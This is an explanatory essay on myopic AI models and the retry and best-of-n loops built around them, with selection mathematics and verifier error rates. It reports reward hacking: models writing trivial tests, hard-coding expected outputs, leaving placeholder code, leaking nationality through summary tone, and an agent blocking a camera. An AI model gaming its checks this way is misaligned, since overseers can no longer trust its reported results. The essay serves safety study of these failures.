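# Retry loops and best-of-n selection around short-horizon AI models

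## Short-horizon models and the loops built around them

In AI safety research, a myopic model is one whose training or reasoning doesn't account for effects beyond its current answer or episode (one run of a task from start to finish). Some researchers have hoped that a short horizon would make AI systems safer, because a model whose objective gives no weight to the future has no incentive to deceive people now for a later advantage.

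People often put a model inside a larger procedure that judges its answers. For example, a script reruns a coding model until the tests pass, or a company generates many answers to one question and shows the customer the highest-scoring one. Such procedures choose answers by their results, so the system as a whole can favour outcomes that are not part of the model's own objective. If the test of success is imperfect, some of those outcomes will be unwanted.

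### Myopic training and myopic cognition

The most exact definition of myopia comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training that adjusts a model so that its actions earn more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the reward r₀ for the current action together with the rewards for all later ones, and shrinks each later reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

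r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With the discount factor γ set to zero, only the immediate reward r₀ remains. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines myopic optimization this way. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. The model learns only from the reward for its immediate action, but an overseer adds to that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training then encourages only long-range plans that look good to the overseer.

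The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a button to illustrate why short-horizon models might be safer. An agent that presses it gets +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode presses it. An agent that holds back gives up reward now for more reward later. Deception can involve the same trade, because a deceptive model behaves well during training, against its own aims, so that it can pursue them once it is in use. A model that reliably presses the button would have no motive to do this.

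Farquhar and colleagues tested a related idea on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the experimenters scored on those same tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did poorly on separate, better tests. Under MONA, the reward for the code was not used to train the test-writing step. Measured reward was lower, but the model did better on the separate tests. The experimenters had prompted the model to start as a "bad programmer" to leave room for learning, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary training.

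Myopic training, in which the objective ignores later effects, does not guarantee myopic cognition, in which the model's own reasoning ignores them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why this is true of large language models. Their first stage of training, on existing text, rewards them for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Doing this well can still require looking further ahead. Predicting the next move in a chess game, for example, involves working out how the opponent will respond several moves ahead. The usual architecture also lets the training signal from later tokens reach the computation done at earlier ones, so training shapes that earlier computation to be useful later. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location at once, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

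This first stage of training leaves out the effect of the model's outputs on the world. The text already exists, so the model's predictions don't change it, and training doesn't reward the model for making the future easier to predict. The essay calls this consequence-blindness, and it is the kind of myopia that matters most for what follows. Consequence-blindness weakens when the training text includes the output of earlier models.

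*General agents contain world models* (2025) considers the strictest form of myopia, an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action. It proves that an observer cannot use this agent's behaviour to put any useful bound on the probabilities that govern its environment. Models in use are far more complex than this agent.

A model that cares only about the present can still act as if it cared about the future. Suppose, as *Open Problems with Myopia* does, that the −10 from the button falls on every agent acting after step 1000, and that an agent does not know which step it is at. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1000, its expected immediate reward from pressing is 1 − 10p. It therefore refrains when p exceeds 10%, which makes it look like an agent with a long horizon.

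More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proposed a model that estimates how probable statements are and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. They warn that if developers used results after deployment as a training signal, selecting outputs or saved versions of the model by their later error would create pressure to steer the world, so their design rules this out. Any goal-directed behaviour the complete system needs goes into scaffolding, the ordinary code that calls the model and controls how its answers are used. Their proof does not cover the safety of goal-directed scaffolding, such as a loop that keeps sampling a model.

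### Verifier, proxy and goal

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes current AI agents as a fixed language model connected to a computer by software called a harness, which runs the two in a loop until they meet some criterion. Coding agents now often have a second loop around the first. In the inner loop, as the 2026 essay *The Coming Loop* explains, the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls another until it produces an answer. In the outer loop, the harness determines whether that answer is final and, if not, sends the model back to work.

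The outer loop needs a verifier, which accepts, rejects or scores each answer. The verifier can be a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. Another common choice is a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer.

The verifier measures a proxy for the goal, which is what people want. For a test suite, the proxy is that the tests pass, and the goal is a program that does its job, including in situations the tests do not cover. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running coding agents overnight, explicitly treats passing tests as the proxy for meeting the specification.

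### Four kinds of loop

In the pseudocode below, each call to `model(...)` samples one answer, which can differ between calls. The simplest loop discards each answer the verifier rejects and stops when it accepts one.

```
repeat:
    answer = model(task)
until verifier accepts answer
return answer
```

Programmers know a close relative of it as the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, after a character in *The Simpsons*. Geoffrey Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives it as one line of Bash, a command language:

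```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line repeatedly feeds the same file of instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Huntley used the technique to build a programming language called CURSED. He instructed the agent to run the tests after each change and commit the code once they passed, and he recommended adding type checkers, security scanners or anything else that could reject bad code. The line has no stopping rule, so Huntley watched the output and decided when to intervene. Unlike the pure form, this loop lets each attempt build on the last, because the files stay on disk even though each run starts with an empty conversation.

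According to Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, Huntley presented the technique at a meetup in June 2025 and published his post that July, and Anthropic released an official plugin in December. The plugin changed the verifier to the model's own statement that it has finished. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page, the loop resends the prompt until the model outputs an agreed completion phrase or the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* quotes and criticizes the passage in the plugin's instructions that forbids the model to say falsely that it has finished, even if it seems stuck.

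Claude Code now also has a built-in command, `/goal`, that lets a separate, smaller model decide whether the work is done. According to Anthropic's documentation, this model reads the conversation after each turn and judges whether the user's condition is met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of raising a home page's score on Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, to 90 or above within five tries. The judging model doesn't run commands or open files, so it sees only what the working model has put into the conversation. The proxy for the goal is therefore a transcript that shows success, which is less direct evidence than a test run by the harness itself.

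Unlike a retry loop, which draws answers until one reaches a pass mark, best-of-n draws a fixed number of answers, n, and keeps the one with the highest score.

```
answers = [model(task), repeated n times]
return the answer with the highest score
```

Developers often score the attempts with a reward model and call the procedure reranking. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions. Choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Even choosing the best of four significantly raised human preference for the answers.

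In both of these loops, the verifier only filters answers from the base distribution, which is the spread of answers the model gives without any selection. The verifier does more than filter when the loop sends its feedback to the model.

```
feedback = none
repeat:
    answer = model(task, feedback)
    feedback = verifier's report on answer
until verifier accepts answer
return answer
```

Most programmers debug by running the tests, reading the error and changing the code. A coding agent can do the same through a "stop hook", a script that runs whenever the agent is about to finish. *Use the Stop hook to drive Claude toward a terminal condition* recommends a script that runs the tests and, if any fail, blocks the agent from stopping and gives it the failure output. The model then writes its next answer with that output in its context. How much of this feedback accumulates depends on the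 harness. *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026) points out that the original Bash loop starts a fresh conversation for each attempt, while the plugin keeps everything in one session, so the third attempt's bad decisions are still in context during the seventh. The essay treats this as pollution. It also means that a model whose goals don't extend to later rounds can still have a detailed record of earlier ones.

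The last loop keeps the best answer so far and asks for a better one.

```
best = model(task)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    new = model(task, best)
    if score(new) > score(best): best = new
return best
```

Someone who presses "regenerate" in a chatbot until satisfied is running the simple retry loop, with themselves as the verifier. If they keep the best draft and ask the model to improve it, they are running this fourth loop. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* was written in a similar way. Its ideas came from a human, but GPT-4 wrote most of the text, and a person chose among its outputs with Loom, a tool that displays alternative continuations as a branching tree. *The Coming Loop* reports that the pattern works well for making software faster, where a machine can try a change, time the result and discard failures. Research agents such as AIDE and Autoresearch apply it to machine-learning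 experiments. Because each round starts from the previous winner, small gains add up, and the final answer can be very different from anything the model would be likely to write in one attempt.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

All four loops optimize the proxy, which helps with the goal only as far as the two are correlated. OpenAI's researchers quote the usual form of Goodhart's law, from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a loop, the score tends to become a worse guide to quality as more selection goes into raising it. An answer that scores well on the proxy without achieving the goal is an example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

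Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking by the number of steps it takes. Writing trivial tests and then poor code is multi-step, because neither action would earn the full reward without the other. Single-step hacking takes only one bad answer. Their example is code that checks for the inputs in the test suite and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Myopic training removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but, as they acknowledge, not for single-step hacking.

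A retry loop can turn that second weakness from a rare event into the usual result. Suppose that on a hard task a model writes a correct function once in 1,000 attempts and a function with hard-coded answers once in 100. Both pass the tests, and everything else fails. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a loop that retries until the tests pass will take about 91 attempts on average and return the hard-coded function ten times out of eleven. This happens even though no attempt takes the others into account, because the loop runs until the verifier accepts an answer, and the verifier wrongly accepts the hard-coded function (a false positive).

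Huntley encountered a milder case while building CURSED. The agent tended to write placeholder code instead of full implementations, which he attributed to models having "been trained to chase their reward function, and the reward function is compiling code". He responded with a sternly worded instruction and more loops that searched for placeholders and added them to the work list. His explanation about training is a practitioner's guess. Whatever the cause, placeholders compile, so a check that tests only for compilation would let them through.

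Another result from *MONA* bears on how much protection a short horizon gives. In a loan-review task, the model had to summarize an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a second step then decided on the loan from the summary alone. When the experimenters based their approval of a summary on the outcome of the decision, which a frozen copy of a model supplied, the tone of the summaries began to reveal the applicant's nationality. The optimization was still myopic, but the approval had brought the outcome back into training. The four loops leave the model's weights unchanged, so outcomes can enter only through the choice of answers and the text of the next prompt. Does such a loop still aim at an outcome that the model inside it does not, and if so, how strongly and with what results?

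## Arguments that a loop can pursue an outcome its model does not

### The Outcome Pump

The idea that retrying alone can bring about an outcome is older than today's language models. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and makes no plans. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user who specifies "heads" and flips a coin will see heads, because the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails. It does not influence the flip itself.

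The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and 1% after tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To get as much money as possible from a machine that dispenses random amounts, the user would lower the reset probability slightly as the sum rises, for example from 99.999999% for $10 to 99.99999% for $100. Time will almost certainly reset in both cases, but a $100 future is ten times as likely to survive as a $10 one.

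In Yudkowsky's main example, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump can't process English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the instruction. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it, but a burning beam kills the user first. If the user had forbidden explosions, she might instead have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The user wanted her alive and well but specified only her distance from the building. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe with such a device unless it contains the whole of human morality.

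Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the example is about the complexity of human values, not AI. The example's parts still correspond closely to those of a retry loop.

| Outcome Pump | Retry loop |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of different futures | Base distribution of the model's answers |
| Resetting time | Discarding an answer and sampling again |
| Specified outcome | Whatever the verifier accepts |
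| Reset probability that falls as the result improves | A score, as in best-of-n |
| Regret Button | A user who can reject the result |
| Mechanical failure if the outcome is too unlikely | A limit on the number of attempts |

The same formula describes both. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y in one attempt, and a(y) the probability that the verifier accepts it. If the loop has no limit on attempts, then

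P(loop returns y) = p(y)·a(y) / Σ p(z)·a(z)

where the sum runs over every possible answer z. For the pump, a(y) is one minus the reset probability. The sum is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so it determines how long the loop runs but not which answers it favours.

The model's objective and horizon affect p(y), but the verifier alone determines a(y). If the verifier checks for an outcome the model gives no weight to, the loop still favours answers that achieve it. The counterpart of the Regret Button here is a loop that retries until the user stops complaining, which will favour good answers but also bad answers whose faults the user doesn't notice.

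### Selection, control and optimizers

Whether this counts as pursuing an outcome depends on the definition. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two types. A selection process creates candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one. It can try any option at any time, trying one doesn't make another better or worse, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single run. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly several paths and keep the best, so it has to correct its course as it flies, and each correction affects which choices remain.

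A retry loop that starts afresh each time is a selection process. The coding agent inside it is closer to a controller, because within one attempt it edits files and runs commands, and each step affects the next. Loops that keep files on disk between attempts, such as Huntley's, mix selection and control, since a bad early change can limit what later attempts achieve. Loops whose attempts affect the outside world also mix them. The Outcome Pump would undo everything that happened in a failed attempt, whereas a loop may discard an answer after the agent has sent an email or spent money.

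In an essay, Demski describes a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects others, as the most basic kind of selection. He considers it weak because it makes only one pass. Natural selection is much more powerful because it acts repeatedly on the survivors. By this standard, a plain retry loop is only a filter, because all its answers come from the same base distribution, however many it draws. A loop that repeatedly improves its best answer so far is closer to natural selection.

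Demski was responding to a stricter definition. "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper on whether trained models can themselves become optimizers, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function". The system must also represent that function explicitly. Whether something counts as an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways of doing so.

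A myopic language model doesn't clearly meet this definition. It can produce an answer without listing candidates and scoring them. It may search internally, for example to predict a chess move, but we don't need to assume that this search uses the loop's acceptance test as its objective.

The loop meets the definition more clearly. Best-of-n has a set of candidates, an explicit score and a line of code that keeps the highest scorer. A retry loop has the same parts, with a score of pass or fail. The search is internal only if the system includes the verifier, so whether the loop meets the definition depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the verifier is a person pressing "regenerate", the system has to include that person, and the objective may exist only as their unstated preferences.

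A system can therefore be an optimizer even if the model inside it isn't. This claim is about the system's structure and doesn't imply that the loop has desires or beliefs, or that it would resist being switched off.

### Conditioning on success

The formula suggests that disaster is less likely than the Outcome Pump story makes it seem. Selection does not change the relative probabilities of answers that the verifier is equally likely to accept. If one of these answers was 100 times as likely as another before selection, it remains so afterwards. A retry loop therefore tends to return an ordinary way of passing the test, and it stops at the first success.

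In the burning building, suppose (with invented numbers) that without the pump there is a 5% chance that firefighters carry the mother to a spot 30 metres away, and a 0.001% chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If the user asks only for her to be outside, a rescue is 5,000 times as likely as an explosion. But Yudkowsky's user rewards distance. If every extra 10 metres makes a future ten times as likely to be kept, the explosion gains a factor of 10 million relative to the rescue and becomes 2,000 times as likely. Much of the danger in the story comes from a score that keeps rising with distance. A simple pass mark, such as being outside, is safer, though a poor one can still admit bad outcomes.

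A language model's base distribution may also be safer than the range of events that physics allows. Yudkowsky points out that a person trying to help wouldn't even consider blowing up the building, but the pump excludes nothing for that reason. A model trained on human writing probably excludes a good deal, because most of its plans resemble ones people would propose.

A plain loop also lacks most of the abilities that make a capable agent worrying. It has no model of its surroundings and keeps nothing from rejected attempts. It can return only what the model could have written in a single attempt. It doesn't protect itself, so anyone who can stop the program can stop the loop. It would return an answer that interfered with shutdown only if the model happened to write one and the verifier happened to accept it.

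In a 2021 dialogue with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how far problem-solving ability can exist without agency, Richard Ngo suggested that AI systems trained mainly to predict could understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. Yudkowsky was sceptical of this as a general hope, but he allowed that a system with shallow understanding might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach through sheer memory and depth of search. Retry loops are well suited to proofs that a machine can check, because passing the check is very close to achieving the goal.

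The reassuring reading is weaker when honest success is rare. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines a related problem in models that predict what a set of "cameras" will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that collects its training data. The predictor is myopic in the consequence-blind sense described earlier. Users can condition it on an observation, such as a camera image of a diamond in a vault, but not on the fact that the diamond is there. A thief might have taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera.

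Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model conditioned on a complete solution to AI alignment might predict what a deceptive AI would write to manipulate its readers, because people are so unlikely to produce such a solution soon. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game would most likely have come from exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. They also suggest that this effect may be limited, because the model might instead infer a world in which alignment research is further along.

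They are concerned with prompts and training that change what the model predicts. A verifier that filters finished answers doesn't change those predictions, but it can still favour answers that succeed for unusual reasons, as in the earlier example where most accepted functions were hard-coded. On a hard task, it could likewise favour answers that pass because of a leaked solution or a fault in the test.

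Another weakness appears when the verifier measures a late outcome. Suppose a company uses a model to write many versions of a sales message, sends each to a different group of customers, and keeps the version that leads to the most renewals a year later. Although the model gave no weight to renewals, the company's selection favours whatever raised them, whether that was useful information or a false impression that cancelling is difficult. The system's horizon is then as long as the verifier's. Waiting a year for each attempt is rarely practical, so this matters most when people can run the attempts in parallel or use a simulation.

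Feedback from failures also weakens the comparison with the pump, because it changes the base distribution. An error message can reveal what the test checks, and the model can then write its next answer to pass that check. This only requires the model to try to pass the test in the current attempt, not to have a long-term goal.

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines an extreme case in which a text-predicting model with no goals or memory, limited to about ten seconds' worth of thought at a time, suggests a script for getting a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The script prompts the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. One call to the model identifies poor coordination between the attempts and returns code to improve it. Later calls lead the system to spread to other machines, add a shared database and shut down competing branches.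 The essay describes the system as "evolving around the model", not inside it.

This is a story, and each step assumes a very capable model. Its script also does far more than a plain retry loop, because it runs whatever code the model writes and carries results forward. The relevant point is only that a model's lack of memory offers little protection once the program around it supplies memory.

### Whether the long horizon has only moved

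Is a system that achieves distant outcomes still myopic in any useful sense if the model inside it is myopic? Evan Hubinger's post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) led to a long argument about a closely related question. Hubinger proposed a model that optimizes only for properties of its own next action. His main example was a model whose objective is to output whatever HCH would output. HCH is an idealized arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The model might have to reason about the distant future to match HCH's answer, but matching it would be the model's only objective, so Hubinger argued that it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

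Yudkowsky objected that a sufficiently useful AI would have to do far-sighted work, such as designing tiny machines that work together over hours and days. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the components are myopic, just as it doesn't matter that transistors contain no models of the future.

A commenter called TekhneMakre interpreted this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans bring about specific distant consequences, the AI must have reasoned about those consequences. When a large assembly of myopic reasoners produces such plans, either the reasoners weren't really myopic or a non-myopic reasoner is running on them. Yudkowsky endorsed this interpretation.

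Hubinger also agreed with the objection but said it didn't apply to his proposal, which involved a single myopic optimizer and no assembly. John Wentworth replied that the assembly wasn't essential. He took the objection to be that some problems inherently require a long horizon, so if a myopic model solves one by imitating HCH, the non-myopia is now in HCH. HCH then becomes the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that isn't capable enough. Another commenter, dxu, compared the proposal to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which makes the impossible step harder to find but doesn't remove it.

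Hubinger answered that he cared only about the kind of myopia that prevents deception. He agreed that a model imitating a deceptive process would be deceptive, so he thought developers should choose an honest process to imitate. dxu, giving his understanding of Yudkowsky's view, doubted that anyone could cleanly separate deception from the planning that makes a system useful. Yudkowsky added that the imitations would be imperfect, and that scaling them up to do vast amounts of work would be deadly. The commenters didn't settle the matter.

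Hubinger's defence doesn't extend to retry loops, because a loop is an assembly. But the conservation law must be modified to cover them. It rests on the assumption that distant consequences come from reasoning about them, whereas a loop can reach them by trial and error. In the sales example, the verifier only has to count renewals, and neither the model nor the company has to know why one message leads to more of them. Because the verifier now supplies the long horizon, an argument based on the model's own horizon doesn't show that the complete system is safe.

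A plain loop can reach only outcomes that its verifier can measure and that its model sometimes produces by chance. It is unlikely to find a design for Yudkowsky's tiny machines unless the model can already do most of the designing.

### What an outcome check could undo

MONA, the training method described earlier, gets its foresight from an overseer's approval instead of from later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

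One experiment used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was meant to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then detect the box and end the episode. An agent with a longer horizon learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for extra reward. The fully myopic agent didn't learn this.

The protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the overseer's approval. The overseer can read an explanation of the action or spend thousands of hours researching its likely effects, but can't wait to see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, and among the safest is for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be. Playing out the rest of the task in a simulator, with the AI choosing the remaining actions, gives up most of MONA's benefit. If the overseer uses the real environment and bases approval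 on the final reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA offers no benefit. The loan-review experiment showed the problem with an intermediate option. A frozen model played out the remaining step, and the tone of the summaries began to reveal nationality.

These results concern training, but a fairly direct inference is that an outcome-checked loop could bring back some of the same behaviour afterwards. In the task where a model writes tests and then code, suppose that a MONA-trained model writes thorough tests in 90% of attempts and weak ones in 10%, and that its code passes thorough tests 10% of the time and weak tests 90% of the time. Attempts that pass thorough tests then make up 9% of all attempts, as do attempts that pass weak tests. A loop that repeats both steps until the code passes will therefore return weak tests half the time, although the model writes them only 10% of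 the time.

The model was trained with the incentives that MONA is designed to provide, and it hasn't learned to write weak tests. The loop, however, restores the connection between the first step and the final result that MONA removed. The effect may be less serious than training on the same outcomes because the model's weights don't change, but the user still receives the selected answer.

Commenters on a blog post about MONA by Farquhar and colleagues suggested something close to such a loop, in which an overseer AI would see the result of an action and undo the action if the result seemed bad. A reply to another question recommended showing the overseer each action's immediate consequence, mainly to prevent simple errors. Both ideas use outcomes, but checking one step at a time gives less opportunity to select a chain of actions that works only as a whole.

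The loop in the coding example could follow the same principle. An overseer would approve the tests before the model wrote any code, and the loop would then retry only the code. The loop would no longer select for weak tests that are easy to pass. But it could still select code that hard-codes the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some of their own MONA experiments.

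## The mathematics of repeated sampling

In the example of a model that writes tests and then code, the loop accepted 18% of attempts. Weak tests appeared in 10% of all attempts but 50% of accepted ones. The size of this effect depends on how selective the loop is and what kinds of mistakes the verifier makes.

Most of the results here assume that attempts are independent draws from one base distribution, so they don't cover loops that show the model its error messages.

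### How much selection a loop applies

Researchers usually measure selection by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the distribution after selection, q, with the base distribution, p:

KL = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The ratio q(y)/p(y) is the factor by which selection makes answer y more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers the system returns, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A divergence of zero means that selection has not changed the distribution, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

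For a retry loop, let s be the chance that the verifier accepts a single attempt. By the formula given for the Outcome Pump, selection multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by 1/s. Since the factor is the same for every answer the loop returns, the average is simple:

KL = log(1/s) = −log s

Researchers at OpenAI give −log s as the amount of selection, in nats, from taking the first sample that falls in a chosen set, where s is the fraction of samples that do. The loop that accepted 18% of attempts therefore applied 1.7 nats, and a loop that accepts one attempt in 1,000 applies 6.9. If the verifier can give different verdicts on the same answer, −log s is only an upper limit, because some rejections are random and don't favor any answer over another.

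Best-of-n needs one more step. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores lower. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting this density into the definition gives log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. Therefore

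KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Number of answers, n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible rise in a normally distributed score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 standard deviations |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.5 |

The last column uses a bound from *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024). If the scores in the base distribution have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, selection can raise the average score by at most σ√(2·KL), where σ measures the spread of the scores. Generating 60,000 answers instead of 64 takes almost 1,000 times as much compute but less than doubles this limit.

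Best-of-n is thus a rather weak form of optimization. On tasks such as summarization, the OpenAI researchers could typically train a model with reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to reach the same point. They add that when the total number of nats is small, best-of-n gains more from each nat than reinforcement learning does.

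Best-of-n can make any given answer at most n times as likely, because the answer has to appear among the n draws. This limits how often it returns rare, harmful answers. If a model writes a certain manipulative message once in a billion attempts, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a billion. For a retry loop the corresponding factor is 1/s, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt. This factor has no fixed limit and is largest on tasks where the verifier accepts almost nothing.

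Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula for divergence, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, but this only doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

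The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 64 answers, each with a probability of at most one in a million, the error is below 0.01 nats. The formula therefore works well for long passages of text or code but can greatly overstate the effect of selecting among yes-or-no answers. Mroueh proved the same upper bound under weaker conditions, which allow different answers to have the same score.

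### Selection in stages

Selection becomes much stronger when it acts repeatedly on its own results. For a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of steps, the divergences add up according to a chain rule:

KL(trajectory) = KL(step 1) + KL(step 2, given step 1) + KL(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) + …

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use this rule in a proof about training language models, where each step is one action in a sequence. The rule also applies to an outer search loop. Suppose a coding agent works in ten steps, and at each step the loop samples ten continuations and keeps the one with the highest score. Each choice adds 1.4 nats, so the total for the trajectory is about 14.

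A single best-of-100 choice among complete programs applies only 3.6 nats, although it generates ten times as many steps, because it runs 100 programs through all ten. Reaching 14 nats with a single choice would require about 3.4 million complete programs. Best-of-100 can make a particular trajectory at most 100 times as likely, whereas ten successive best-of-10 choices can make it up to ten billion times as likely. These figures quantify Demski's comparison between a filter and natural selection.

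Blockwise best-of-n is a milder version for ordinary text, in which the system chooses among short stretches of text while it is still writing the answer. According to Beirami and colleagues, it can generally match ordinary best-of-n's trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

The total grows this way only if later steps build on the earlier winners. If a loop keeps its best answer so far but draws every new answer from the base distribution, it is equivalent to best-of-n over all the draws, and 100 draws still apply only 3.6 nats.

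The sum also describes the whole trajectory, and the shift in any part of it, such as the final output, can be much smaller but never larger. If an agent writes ten drafts, each independent of the one before, the final draft reflects only the tenth choice, or 1.4 nats. In the test-writing example, the 1.7 nats apply to the tests and the code together, while the shift from 10% to 50% weak tests accounts for only 0.5 nats.

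The number of nats does not measure what the selection favours. Ten choices based on the code's readability and ten based on its speed could each apply 14 nats and lead to very different programs.

### A verifier that makes mistakes

A proof checker accepts almost no wrong answers, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that coding and reasoning tasks usually have to rely on imperfect verifiers, such as unit tests and model judges, which produce false positives. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often a loop with an imperfect verifier succeeds.

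Let p now be the probability that one attempt is correct. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. For a single attempt, then,

a = t·p is the chance that the answer is correct and the verifier accepts it, and

s = a + f·(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts the answer at all.

For the loop to return a correct answer on attempt k, the verifier must reject the first k − 1 attempts and then accept a correct one. This has probability (1 − s)^(k−1)·a. Adding up these probabilities for a loop that may make N attempts gives the chance of success:

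S = a + (1 − s)·a + (1 − s)²·a + … = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor in the large brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer within N attempts, and it approaches one as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It doesn't depend on N, so no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above this precision ceiling.

The table shows what happens with a seemingly good verifier, which never rejects a correct answer and accepts only 2% of wrong ones.

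| Chance that one attempt is correct | Precision ceiling | Coverage after 100 attempts | Chance that the loop returns a correct answer within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | almost 100% | 98% |
| 1 in 20 | 72% | 99% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 63% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 4% |

The same verifier is reliable on the easiest task and almost useless on the hardest. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p·t to (1 − p)·f, so accepted answers are reliable only if the false-positive rate is low compared with the model's success rate. To reach a 90% ceiling on the hardest task, the verifier could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers. The same arithmetic gives a ceiling of one in eleven for the earlier example of hard-coded functions.

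Wrongly rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, though by less. If the verifier in the table rejected half of all correct answers, its ceiling on the task with a 1-in-20 success rate would fall from 72% to 57%.

In this model, extra attempts never reduce the chance of a correct answer, but they replace visible failures with wrong answers that the user can't recognize. On the hardest task, a loop limited to 100 attempts returns a correct answer 4% of the time, a wrong answer 84% and nothing 12%. A user who would rather have no program than a broken one is better off without the loop.

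Fewer attempts are safer. Iyengar shows that false positives reduce the chance of success by at most N·f compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false-positive rate. With five attempts and a 2% false-positive rate, the loss is at most ten percentage points.

If the verifier's errors are independent from one check to the next, requiring two acceptances lowers the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.04% and raises the ceiling on the hardest task from 5% to 71%. But if the verifier accepts the same 2% of wrong answers every time, as a fixed test suite would, the second check doesn't help. Iyengar's model allows for anything between these extremes. In that model, taking a majority vote over repeated checks raises the ceiling only if the vote lowers the ratio of false acceptances to true ones.

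#### What a long wait reveals

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with an average over many tasks can mislead. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, tried 128 mathematics problems and succeeded in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

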